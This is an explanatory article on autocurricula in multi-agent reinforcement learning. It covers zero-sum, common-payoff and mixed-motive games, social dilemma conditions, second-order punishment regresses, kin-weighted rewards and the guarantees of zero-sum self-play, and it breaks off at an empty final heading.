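# Autocurricula from Cooperation and Social Dilemmas

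## What a self-generated curriculum is, and three kinds of game

An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that arises because interacting agents keep adapting to one another. When one agent changes its behaviour, the best behaviour for the others changes too, and their adjustments alter the problem the first agent faces. The name comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The idea has older roots in evolutionary biology, where an improvement in a predator changes what its prey must do to survive.

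The best-known autocurricula come from head-to-head competition. For example, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports six phases of strategy in a game of hide-and-seek. Less is settled about cooperation, where partners who share all or part of a goal also have to adapt to each other. Their adaptation might lead to harder problems and new abilities, or it might end in an agreement that leaves them nothing more to learn.

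### Agents, rewards and self-play

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it observes, and in most recent systems this rule is a neural network. After each action, the environment returns a reward, a number that scores the immediate result.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust an agent's policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formulation, in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1.

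The rules of the environment usually stay fixed when only one agent is learning. When several agents learn together, each is part of the others' environment, so any improvement in one agent's policy changes the problem for the rest. Du and colleagues count this instability among the main difficulties of the field, but an autocurriculum uses it for training.

Self-play trains an agent against or alongside current or past copies of itself. In a two-player contest, the opponent stays close to the learner's level and can exploit each weakness in the learner's policy. The copies can also be teammates, in which case both partners come from the same training run.

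### Three kinds of game

Game theorists sort interactions by how the players' rewards relate. In each table below, two players choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, both players show a coin, and the row player wins if the coins match.

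| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell is good for both players, and an opponent can exploit any predictable choice. Chess and Go belong to this class.

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so their only problem is coordination. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road do equally well whether both keep left or both keep right.

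| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The drivers' interests don't conflict, but the payoffs give them no reason to expect one side over the other. Larger team games add a second difficulty, because a single reward for the whole team doesn't show whose action earned it. Du and colleagues note that some agents may stop contributing as a result.

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Du and colleagues give the example of a football team. Players who care only about winning have identical interests. If the club also pays each player a bonus for every goal they score, a player may shoot when passing would be better for the team, although the bonus still broadly encourages winning. If the opposing manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal, each player has a private incentive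 to work against the team, and the game becomes a social dilemma. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it.

The boundaries between the three classes are gradual. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, treat the balance of cooperation and competition as continuous, with team games at one end and zero-sum games at the other. They also observe that benchmarks have covered mixed-motive games less systematically than either extreme, although most economically important interactions have this form. One class of game can also occur inside another. In hide-and-seek, the two teams play a zero-sum game against each other, while the members of each team share a reward.

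### The arithmetic of a social dilemma

The standard social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect. The possible payoffs are R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. The table below shows the payoffs when T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

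| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects scores 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so defecting always gains one point. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

These numbers come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Under its definition, a two-player game is a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy the first three conditions below and at least one of the last two.

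| Condition | Meaning | In this game |
|---|---|---|
| R > P | Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection | 3 > 1 |
| R > S | Mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone | 3 > 0 |
| 2R > T + S | Mutual cooperation beats taking turns to exploit each other | 6 > 4 |
| T > R (greed) | Exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with one | 4 > 3 |
| P > S (fear) | Mutual defection beats cooperating with a defector | 1 > 0 |

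The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both greed and fear. Chicken, with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, contains only greed, because a player would like to exploit a cooperator but would rather cooperate with a defector than have both defect. The Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, contains only fear. This difference affects how long players keep adapting. In the Stag Hunt, two players who have settled on cooperation have no reason to change, whereas in the other two games each could still gain by defecting.

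With more than two players, payoffs depend on how many cooperate. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* generalizes the two-player conditions to this case. Everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect. Fear means that defectors out-earn cooperators when few players cooperate, and greed means that defectors out-earn them when many do. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) still uses the two-player conditions, but applies them to games with unequal payoffs and requires the inequalities to hold for each player separately.

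### Choosing a strategy and learning to carry it out

In a payoff table, cooperation is a single move. In most real dilemmas, cooperating takes time and skill, can be partial, and is something people adjust as they see what others are doing. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, which is played over many steps and in which cooperating and defecting are whole learned policies.

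Formally, it consists of a Markov game (one that moves from state to state according to the players' joint actions) and two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. Researchers pair policies from the two sets in all four combinations, average the long-run rewards, and enter the results in a two-by-two table. The game qualifies if the resulting R, P, S and T satisfy the conditions above for at least one starting state. Because behaviour is a matter of degree, researchers have to choose thresholds for the two sets. A policy might count as cooperative below one level of aggression and as defecting above a higher one, while policies between the two levels belong to neither set.

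Their two games differ in ways that a payoff table doesn't capture. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while after two hits. Hits earn no reward and only help the shooter by leaving it alone with the apples. Frequent firing counts as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward when both are close by, so hunting alone counts as defection. Under some settings, both games yielded Prisoner's Dilemma tables, which would make them the same game if judged by payoffs alone.

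In Gathering, defection is harder to learn than cooperation, because hitting a moving rival requires aim, while picking apples requires almost no attention to the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder, because the wolves have to coordinate their approach. When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, defection rose in Gathering and fell in Wolfpack. The networks were tiny by present standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default, so the result is weak evidence of how a modern system would behave. It does show that an agent in such a game has to learn both which strategy to choose and how to carry it out, and that extra capacity can increase either cooperation or defection.

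### The problem problem

Two years later a DeepMind group with some of the same members built a general theory on that distinction. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a solitary player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the grid, and a player who has found it has nothing more to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

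Like the solitary player, an agent that learns alone can become only as skilled as its environment allows. Raising that limit means building more and richer environments, which the 2019 paper compares to designing video games. Leibo and colleagues call this bottleneck "the problem problem". *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report on simulated worlds for training agents, again describes practice environments as the limit on what agents can learn and new ones as costly to build. Its remedy is to have coding agents write the worlds as programs, which saves labour, but the tasks still come from outside the game.

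Leibo and colleagues propose that other learners can supply new challenges. They define an autocurriculum as a "self-generated sequence of challenges" that arises when adaptive units adapt to one another. An adaptive unit is anything that learns or evolves, such as a species, a reinforcement learning agent or a society. A challenge is a change in how well one policy does relative to the alternatives. The change can be welcome. For example, an animal that drifts to an empty island may find that foraging methods that failed on the crowded mainland now work.

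A sequential game can generate its own curriculum because players must learn both which strategy to choose and how to carry it out. Suppose one player switches strategy, and this changes the other player's best reply. The other player must then learn to carry out the new reply, step by step, in the environment. Once it can, the first player's strategy may no longer be the best available, which gives the first player something new to learn.

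This also changes how agents try new things. Reinforcement learning textbooks describe a trade-off between exploitation (doing what has worked so far) and exploration (trying something else in case it works better). In an autocurriculum, an agent can keep doing whatever currently looks best and still end up in unfamiliar situations, because the other agents have changed what is best. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". Their paper is a manifesto that argues from biology, history and other groups' experiments. Their main claim is only that such dynamics sometimes appear, and that they grow more complex only under certain conditions.

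### Challenges from rivals and challenges from within

Leibo and colleagues divide challenges by where they originate. An exogenous challenge comes from competition with another adaptive unit at the same level, as when a rival player, species or firm changes its strategy. An endogenous challenge comes from conflict or miscoordination among a unit's own parts. Their examples include cancer, in which cells multiply at the body's expense, and the overgrazing of a common pasture, where each herder gains by adding animals but the village loses its grass. A group can face both kinds of challenge, but an individual with no separately adapting parts can face only exogenous ones.

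Whether a challenge is exogenous or endogenous depends on whether one considers the individual or the group. When one player in Gathering learns to shoot the other, the challenge is exogenous to the victim but endogenous to the pair, who could have shared the apples. In a common-payoff game, the team is the natural unit, and miscoordination is the only internal threat. Social dilemmas add conflict. A group may respond with an institution, which is a system of rules, norms or beliefs that changes its members' incentives, but Leibo and colleagues argue that each such solution tends to create another dilemma.

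### Four tests

A changing environment is not enough to create an autocurriculum, and an autocurriculum may not lead to greater skill. Four questions help tell these cases apart.

1. Does the new challenge come from other agents' adaptation? Some recent authors use "autocurriculum" for any automatic choice of tasks. Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs*, have a model watch videos of a team playing the combat game StarCraft and choose the team's next task. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) applies the word to methods that generate harder environments by mutating successful ones. The players in the first case cooperate, but an outside teacher sets the sequence. A useful check is to freeze the other agents' policies: if the new challenges keep coming, their source lies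 elsewhere.

2. Does the challenge need new skills? If all other drivers switch from left to right, a driver must switch too, which is a challenge in the sense defined above, yet a driver who can already keep to either side has no new ability to learn. Escalation means an autocurriculum whose later challenges demand skills that the earlier ones did not. More defection, or more cooperation, does not by itself meet that standard.

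3. Do skills accumulate, or do they cycle? In rock-paper-scissors a population can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock indefinitely, with every step a sound reply to the one before. Forgetting produces similar loops in richer games, because a policy that has lost its answer to an old strategy lets that strategy return. Successful self-play systems usually guard against this by training against a varied stock of past versions as well as the latest. Dropping an old technique does not always signal a cycle, however. As Leibo and colleagues point out, the Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human opening patterns and later abandoned some of them for new variations. Matches between early and late versions can help to distinguish progress from repetition.

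4. Do the skills work outside the training population? Agents that have learned only with one another may depend on shared habits that no stranger has. Du and colleagues describe what an agent needs with unfamiliar partners in mixed-motive games: it must cooperate with those who reciprocate, withstand those who try to exploit it, and adjust to conventions it has not met before. New tasks pose a separate difficulty from new partners, and competition gives no guarantee there either, since Baker and colleagues found only modest advantages when they moved their hide-and-seek agents to other tasks.

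## The case that solving one social dilemma creates the next

Groups usually solve social dilemmas with rules, which someone then has to maintain. Leibo and colleagues base their case for endogenous autocurricula on the argument that maintaining the rules is often a social dilemma too, so a group that solves one soon faces another. If this continued from level to level, cooperation could give learners new challenges without any outside rival.

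The argument starts with shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. Keeping people out is hard, and each user gains by taking more even as the group loses. One person's restraint cannot save the resource. Leibo and colleagues conclude that no individual innovation can solve such a dilemma, because a solution has to change the behaviour of a critical fraction of the group.

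An institution can resolve a social dilemma by changing individual incentives. If the group agrees to punish overuse, for example, taking too much may no longer be the best choice for anyone. Leibo and colleagues therefore count a new institution as an innovation by the group as a whole. But the institution depends on the same people, and each of them would prefer to benefit from enforcement while others do the punishing, which is called second-order free-riding. Another institution could punish these free-riders, but people would have to maintain it too. Leibo and colleagues call this a "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas and illustrate it with a society that hires watchmen and then needs someone to watch them. They suggest that the resulting challenges may grow steadily in scope and complexity.

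Social scientists had described this regress long before. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000) summarised the accepted theory of collective action, in which creating rules that make people contribute is itself a second-order dilemma. According to *The hidden economy of esteem*, a generation of social theorists held a stricter view, that if free-riding explains why people don't keep their streets clean, it also explains why they have no effective norm against litter. These theorists took the regress as a reason to doubt that norms could work, whereas Leibo and colleagues treat it as a possible source of new abilities.

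### Five players and a fine

A small game shows how the second dilemma arises. Five players each hold 10 units and choose whether to put them into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all five, including those who gave nothing.

If all five contribute, the pot grows from 50 to 100 and each player gets 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. A lone defector keeps 10 and receives 16 from the pot, for a total of 26, while each contributor gets 16. A contribution of 10 returns only 4 to the player who makes it, so a player always gains 6 by defecting.

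No player can escape this alone, because a single contributor among four defectors ends up with 4 instead of 10. Contributors do better than they would with no cooperation only if at least three players contribute, and even then each could gain by defecting.

Now suppose that players can punish a defector after each round. Each punisher pays 1, and the defector loses 2.25 for each punisher.

| Punishers | Total fine | Defector's payoff | Payoff from contributing | Does defecting pay? |
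|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 17 | 20 | No |
| 3 | 6.75 | 19.25 | 20 | No |
| 2 | 4.5 | 21.5 | 20 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.25 | 23.75 | 20 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 26 | 20 | Yes |

With four punishers, the fines for defecting exceed the gain. Three punishers are still enough to deter defection, so one of the four can safely stop and save 1 each time someone defects. If a second punisher stops for the same reason, the fines no longer deter anyone.

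The group could extend its fines to players who fail to punish. Skipping a punishment saves only 1, so a single fine of 2.25 would deter it. Someone would still have to give up 1 to impose that fine, and each player would again prefer that someone else do it. Leibo and colleagues cite research on pre-state societies whose norms condemn people who leave enforcement to others, as evidence that real societies face this second-level problem.

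### Why the series might shrink

The main objection is that punishers lose less as punishment succeeds. Contributors give something up in every round, whereas punishers do so only when someone defects, and defections are rare where punishment works. In the example, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 6 in every round. If one defection occurs in fifty rounds, punishing it lowers each punisher's payoff by an average of 0.02 per round. Leibo and colleagues trace this asymmetry between cooperating and punishing to *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003), which studies why people punish non-cooperators even in one-shot encounters.

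Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, had already modeled many levels of punishment. People at the first level punish those who fail to contribute, people at the second level punish those who fail to punish, and so on up to a last level. Anyone who intends to cooperate or punish mistakenly fails to do so with a small probability e.

Suppose that almost everyone in a group of N people cooperates and punishes, that each person makes mistakes at rate e, and that each act of punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by φ. First-level punishers then earn about Neφ less than those who don't punish, because they punish about Ne mistaken defectors. At the second level the gap is about (Ne)²φ, since there is nothing to punish unless one person defects by mistake and another mistakenly lets it pass. Each further level multiplies the gap by Ne, so the gap shrinks with each level whenever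 Ne is below 1. If the five players in the example make mistakes 2 percent of the time, Ne is 0.1, and the gap at each level is a tenth of the gap at the level below.

The gap never reaches zero, so people who copied only the most successful members of the group would still gradually stop punishing. Henrich and Boyd therefore add a second habit, copying the majority. However weak this habit is, at some level it outweighs the small gain from shirking. Punishment at that level becomes stable, which makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and this usually continues down the levels until cooperation itself is stable.

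The model also requires little conformity. If α is the weight, from 0 to 1, that people give to copying the majority, its minimum at level i is about (eφ/ρ)(Ne)^(i−1), where ρ is the loss to the person punished. With the example's values of φ = 1 and ρ = 2.25, this is about 0.009 at the first level and 0.0009 at the second. Without any punishment, α would have to exceed 0.5, and Henrich and Boyd dismiss such values because useful new practices could then never spread. Their model has a second stable state in which nobody cooperates or punishes, so it explains the survival of punishment better than its origin. To explain the origin, they propose selection between groups, in which groups that happen to cooperate prosper and their neighbours copy them.

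Upper levels of punishment pose a problem for an autocurriculum because they are rarely needed. In the example, an occasion for third-level punishment arises about once in a thousand rounds, so a program that learns by trial and error would get almost no practice at it. Henrich and Boyd themselves doubt that people punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and they describe an infinite series of this kind as resembling a "mathematical trick".

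### When upkeep is not a dilemma

The series can also stop when someone has enough private reason to keep the institution going. In the example, once only three players punish, any of them who stops punishing gets 16 instead of 20, because the fifth player then defects. Three punishers and one second-order free-rider can therefore be stable, provided each punisher knows that the other two could not deter the fifth player.

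Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, built an evolutionary model on this effect. In its standard setting, groups of 18 interact for an average of 25 rounds. Members who are willing to punish first signal this, and they punish only if enough others signal too. Punishers lose less when they act together. If a lone punisher loses a payoff of k, ten punishers lose k/100 each and k/10 altogether.

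Punishers do better than non-punishers only in groups that contain exactly the number of punishers required. In other groups they do slightly worse, either because there are too few of them and the effort of signalling is wasted, or because the group has enough punishers without them. When the benefits of cooperation are high enough, these gains and losses balance, and the population settles into a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers. Its members earn more on average than those of a population without punishers. Second-order free-riding continues, but it creates no new problem to solve. Among unrelated people, punishers have to be fairly common before selection favours them, but modest relatedness within groups lets them spread from small numbers.

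The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn (1996) also shows that providing a collective good doesn't always involve a dilemma. In what he calls the privileged game, each person's private interest coincides with the group's. Enforcement in the example comes close to this. Each contributor loses 4 from a defection, so a contributor who could hire three watchmen for 1 each would gain by paying for all of them, although they would prefer someone else to pay.

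Heckathorn also describes an altruist's dilemma, which arises when a collective good is worth too little relative to its cost. The two middle payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma then swap, so everyone is worse off if all contribute than if nobody does. If policing the pot cost each of the five players 11 per round, a fully cooperative group would earn 9 each, less than the 10 each player started with. Such a group should abandon the institution rather than add another to protect it.

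An earlier article, *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (Heckathorn, 1989), found cooperation surprisingly robust at the second level compared with the first, and gave hypocrisy a role in starting collective action. The example suggests why hypocrisy could help. Every extra contributor is worth 4 to each group member, including defectors, so a player who contributes nothing still gains from fines that make others contribute.

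Experiments with people also suggest that second-order dilemmas are often manageable. In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran gave participants a public goods game in which they could build a system of penalties through voluntary effort. Participants kept their effort high when it cost little relative to the benefits of the public good.

Punishment may also not need to be as strong as the payoffs imply. Shinada and Yamagishi (2007), in *Punishing free riders*, separated the effect of fearing a penalty from the effect of being reassured that others face one. Students in groups of three each received 800 yen and chose how much to give. For each yen a student gave, the other two players each received one yen and the giver received nothing. One set of participants faced no penalties, another believed that they alone could be penalised, and a third knew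 that all three players could be. The average contributions were about 240, 346 and 435 yen, so fear of a penalty added about 106 yen and reassurance about 90. The experimenter imposed the penalties in this first study, so the players did not have to pay for them, but the pattern held in a second study where they did.

Reassurance matters because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to do so. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000), Ostrom models groups that contain conditional cooperators and willing punishers as well as self-interested players. If some members are willing to punish without a further incentive, the regress ends with them. These findings all concern people, who bring learned norms to the laboratory, whereas artificial agents that start from random behaviour have none.

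### The reply: someone has to watch

Leibo and colleagues answer these objections in a separate box. They accept that punishment may be cheap where violations are easy to see, as with farmland use. But monitoring many shared resources is expensive, and the cost doesn't fall when people behave well. A fishery has to pay for patrols even in a year without poaching.

Now suppose that each of the four punishers must spend 1 per round on watching, whether or not anyone defects. When everyone contributes, the four watchers get 19 and the fifth player gets 20. A player who stops watching gains 1 in every round, instead of only in the rare rounds when someone defects. If checking on the watchers costs just as much, the same gap appears between players who check and players who don't. The table below adds this fixed cost of monitoring to Henrich and Boyd's calculation, which doesn't include one.

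| Level | Offence | Average cost per round without monitoring | With monitoring at 1 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failing to contribute | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Failing to punish a defector | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 3 | Failing to punish a non-punisher | 0.001 | 1.001 |

The reply refutes the claim that higher levels always become negligible. If checking takes a fixed amount of effort at every level, a very weak tendency to copy the majority may not stabilise punishment at any level. But the reply holds only if each level requires that full effort. If the watchers work in plain sight, or sign a register that anyone can read, checking on them takes almost no effort and the series still ends.

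The argument about indispensable members also holds when monitoring is costly. When exactly three players watch, each gets 19 by staying and 16 by leaving, so all three have reason to stay. But the players need a way to agree on who the three will be. Leibo and colleagues also criticise models of coordinated punishment for leaving out the cost of coordination. In Ostrom's case studies of communities that manage their own resources, members invest in complex and fairly expensive procedures so that the group regards its sanctions as legitimate and no individual bears too much of the cost. The criticism is only partly fair to Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, whose model includes a signalling cost for every willing punisher, set in the standard case at one and a half times the cost of cooperating in one round. However, each punisher bears this cost only once per group, while a real community may have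 to renew its agreements for as long as it exists.

Their third point is about reputation. Some theorists propose that people who shirk one duty lose standing in other dealings, which would deter shirking without a special fine. Leibo and colleagues reply that someone then has to assign reputations and pass them on, and that people can cheat by inflating their own.

Monitoring, coordination and reputation would require agents to learn different things. A fixed monitoring fee creates a dilemma at each level, but each dilemma is about the same size as the last and calls for the same skill, so the series would continue without getting harder. Coordination adds a new task, though a group that has found a workable procedure can keep using it. Reputation is the most likely to produce harder challenges, because those who fake a good reputation can adapt. As they get better at appearing honest, the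 others have to get better at detecting them. The same could happen with monitoring if poachers learned to avoid patrols. In both cases, the challenges get harder because some members of the group are competing with others.

### Solutions with side effects

An institution can also create a new problem even when enough people maintain it. *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms (2006)* reports computer simulations of groups that rewarded contributions and whose members put social pressure on one another. Peer pressure supported the collective good over a broad range of conditions, but when members had to compete for the rewards, norms that discouraged contributions could emerge. In a workplace, for example, a prize for the most productive worker gives colleagues a reason to resent anyone who works too hard.

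Free enforcement can leave a group worse off. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, participants in groups of ten could punish one another, and the experimenters varied the price. In one experiment, groups whose members paid one cent to punish earned more than groups that punished for free, because free punishment was severe enough to reduce the whole group's earnings. All four one-cent lineages used punishment less at first and came to rely on it only later.

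Both studies support a modest version of the no-free-lunch claim, in which solutions to social dilemmas tend to have side effects that someone has to manage. Each study shows only one step, from a solution to a new problem. The argument for an autocurriculum requires many such steps, with new skills needed at later ones.

Outside pressure can also interrupt the series of dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues note that competition between groups tends to resolve conflicts within them, because members share an interest in winning. For example, ant colonies that maintain internal cooperation are more likely to prevail over other colonies. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found a similar effect in people, who were more willing to punish defectors in their own group when it was competing with another. Competition did not change how often people punished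 cooperators. A rival group can thus replace internal dilemmas as the source of new challenges.

### Two loops that might make innovations accumulate

Leibo and colleagues accept that an autocurriculum can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, without lasting progress. They also recognize that their argument, as it stands, would apply to other animals, which compete and cooperate too, yet only humans have accumulated technology and institutions on a large scale. They attribute this difference to humans' unusually long cultural memory. They describe two feedback loops, each combining a source of new challenges with a ratchet that preserves the solutions.

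The first is the cumulative culture loop. As a population grows, more people compete for the same resources, which leads some of them to innovate. Others copy whatever helps them to survive, so the innovation spreads and the population grows further. Accurate copying acts as a ratchet, letting people build on earlier inventions instead of starting again. Large populations also lose fewer techniques, because one that many people practise is less likely to be lost than one known to a single artisan. The loop can continue until the population reaches an environmental limit that innovation cannot overcome.

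The second is the self-domestication loop, which depends on conflict within the group. A larger population can avoid running short of resources if it produces them efficiently, but it gives people who break norms more opportunity to live off others. One norm violation is reactive aggression, especially by young men. Small-scale societies have often responded with coordinated punishment, including execution. Over many generations, such punishment would make genes for aggression rarer, much as breeders may have turned wolves into dogs.

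People who meet fewer aggressive individuals can safely be more tolerant of strangers. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this tolerance may have helped communication improve and language eventually develop. Better communication makes punishment easier to coordinate, and gossip helps people judge more accurately who deserves it. Stronger institutions then reduce aggression further. The ratchet in this loop is partly genetic, and Leibo and colleagues think it might accumulate institutions indefinitely.

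Only the second loop supports the idea that internal dilemmas drive progress. In the first, the pressure comes from competition for scarce resources, and cooperation matters mainly because people learn from each other. The second describes escalation, since language is a major new ability. But it is a hypothesis about human prehistory that combines separate findings on punishment, domestication and gossip, and part of it works through genetic change over many generations. It gives little guidance on whether artificial learners would go through similar stages, or how quickly.

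In 2019 the evidence from artificial agents was slight. Leibo and colleagues report only "hints" of emergent institutions in simulations of shared resources, including one in which some agents learned to punish overuse. They list as open questions whether the no-free-lunch property can be formalised, which experiments could demonstrate or refute it, and how to reproduce the two loops in a computer. Henrich and Boyd's equations partly answer the first question, because they describe how the incentive to shirk changes from one level of punishment to the next. But an escalating series would require agents that invent new kinds of institution, which the equations don't describe.

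### Rewards weighted by kinship

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) later proposed using kinship, rather than institutions, to keep creating social challenges. Each agent has an artificial genotype, which is a short string of numbers. The similarity h between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their strings match. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus the payoffs of all other agents, each multiplied by that agent's similarity h to it. The payoff of an agent with an identical genotype therefore counts as much as its own, and the payoff of an agent with no matching positions doesn't count.

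Suppose that cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma takes c from an agent and gives b to the other. If h is the similarity between their genotypes, cooperating changes the first agent's reward by hb − c, so it raises that reward whenever h is greater than c/b. Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, which predicts when a tendency to help relatives can persist. For example, the genotypes 1111 and 1110 have a similarity of 0.75. If c is 1 and b is 2, cooperating raises the agent's reward by 0.5, and the dilemma disappears.

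Rosseau and colleagues tested this reward in two sets of simulations. In the first, 64 agents all played one another, one for each possible genotype of six two-valued genes. Agents could tell their opponents apart but couldn't see their genotypes, so they had to learn by trial and error how to treat each one. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them was above the threshold predicted by Hamilton's rule. If the cost of cooperating was half the benefit, for example, the rule would favour cooperation with opponents that shared at least four of the six genes. When each agent received only its own payoff, all of them defected.

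In the second set, agents could not tell their opponents apart and had to treat them all alike. Rosseau and colleagues placed them in eight communities of eight, with identical genotypes within each community, and varied how often links crossed between communities. The agents cooperated more when most of their links were to relatives and when the benefit was large compared with the cost. Without the kin-weighted reward, they still cooperated, but less.

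Rosseau and colleagues predict that such rewards can lead to an arms race, in which each new strategy improves on the earlier adaptations of other agents. *Toward Evolutionary Autocurricula*, an earlier, 2022 version of the work, contains the same prediction. The experiments don't test it, because cooperating is a single move, the agents consider only the immediate reward, and they have nothing more to learn once they have found the right response to each opponent. When two agents are similar enough, the reward removes their dilemma and no second one follows.

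The planned test uses Neural MMO, a simulated world in which agents search for food and water, fight and, in the proposed version, reproduce with occasional mutations. As the population changed, so would which relatives are worth helping. In one scenario, type A shares 60 percent of its genes with both B and C, while B and C share only 20 percent with each other. If food ran short, B and C might become enemies, and A might learn to mediate between them or to join one against the other. Either would take more skill than choosing to cooperate in a payoff table. But Rosseau and colleagues expect these conflicts to arise when the population outgrows its resources, so an arms race in this world could result as much from competition for food as from kinship. Runs with plentiful food and the same genotypes would help separate the two causes.

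## The case for competition, and the case for varied tasks

Two other accounts of what keeps agents learning don't rely on internal dilemmas. The first is that competition keeps them learning, because when an opponent improves, the learner has to improve too. The second is that a steady supply of new worlds, goals and partners can teach agents, whether they compete or cooperate.

### An opponent of matching strength

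A learner gains little from an opponent it always beats or never beats, because nothing it tries changes the result. Self-play avoids both cases, since a copy of the learner is about as skilled as the learner. Leibo and colleagues cite TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that could compete with human experts, as an early example. Go and chess programs later achieved much more with self-play, and researchers have recently begun to train language models on zero-sum games.

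A rival also gains from the learner's mistakes, so it has an incentive to look for them, whereas a teammate usually does better by working around them. If one player in a ball game keeps dropping the ball, the others may stop passing to that player, who then never learns to catch.

Some theories of human evolution use the same reasoning. Leibo and colleagues describe one in which our ancestors needed intelligence mainly to manipulate others and climb the group's hierarchy. Each gain in cleverness made the social world harder for everyone else, until anatomy prevented the brain from growing further.

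### What the mathematics guarantees

Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies also has a value v. One player has a strategy, possibly a random mixture of moves, that guarantees an average win of at least v against any opponent, and the other has a strategy that limits the average loss to at most v. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against everyone.

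Learners can approach an equilibrium by practice. In fictitious play, each player counts the opponent's past moves, treats their proportions as the opponent's strategy, and plays the best reply to it. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, note that this procedure converges in zero-sum games. The table below shows fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors between two copies of a program that both open with rock and keep their current move when two replies are equally good. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The last column gives the best reply's average winnings per round against the moves so far.

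| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply | Average win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Paper | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Scissors | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Rock | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | Paper | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | Scissors | 0.16 |
| 46 | 10 | 15 | 21 | Rock | 0.13 |

The moves never settle. The copies play rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, and so on in ever longer runs, but the overall proportions approach a third each. After 571 rounds, the best reply to those proportions would win only 0.035 per round on average.

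The same guarantee covers any two learners with low regret. A player's regret is how much more per round the player would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout. Suppose the row player won u per round, and neither player's regret is more than ε. Then no row strategy could have won more than u + ε per round against the column player's average behaviour, and no column strategy could have held the row player's average behaviour below u − ε. If both players adopt their averages, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies. The argument depends on the game being zero-sum, because otherwise u would not measure both players' results.

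The guarantee therefore requires two players, exactly opposed payoffs, a finite number of strategies, and a player who uses the average of its past behaviour. Neural networks meet the last requirement only roughly, because training finds an approximate best reply and a program can store only a sample of its past versions. With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player whose opponents change their strategies.

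Zero-sum equilibria also have an advantage when agents that trained separately play each other. If two training runs each reach an equilibrium, a player from one run and an opponent from the other are in equilibrium too, since each still secures its side of v. Common-payoff games don't guarantee this. If one pair of drivers has learned to keep left and another pair to keep right, a driver from each pair will collide.

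### Where competition stops

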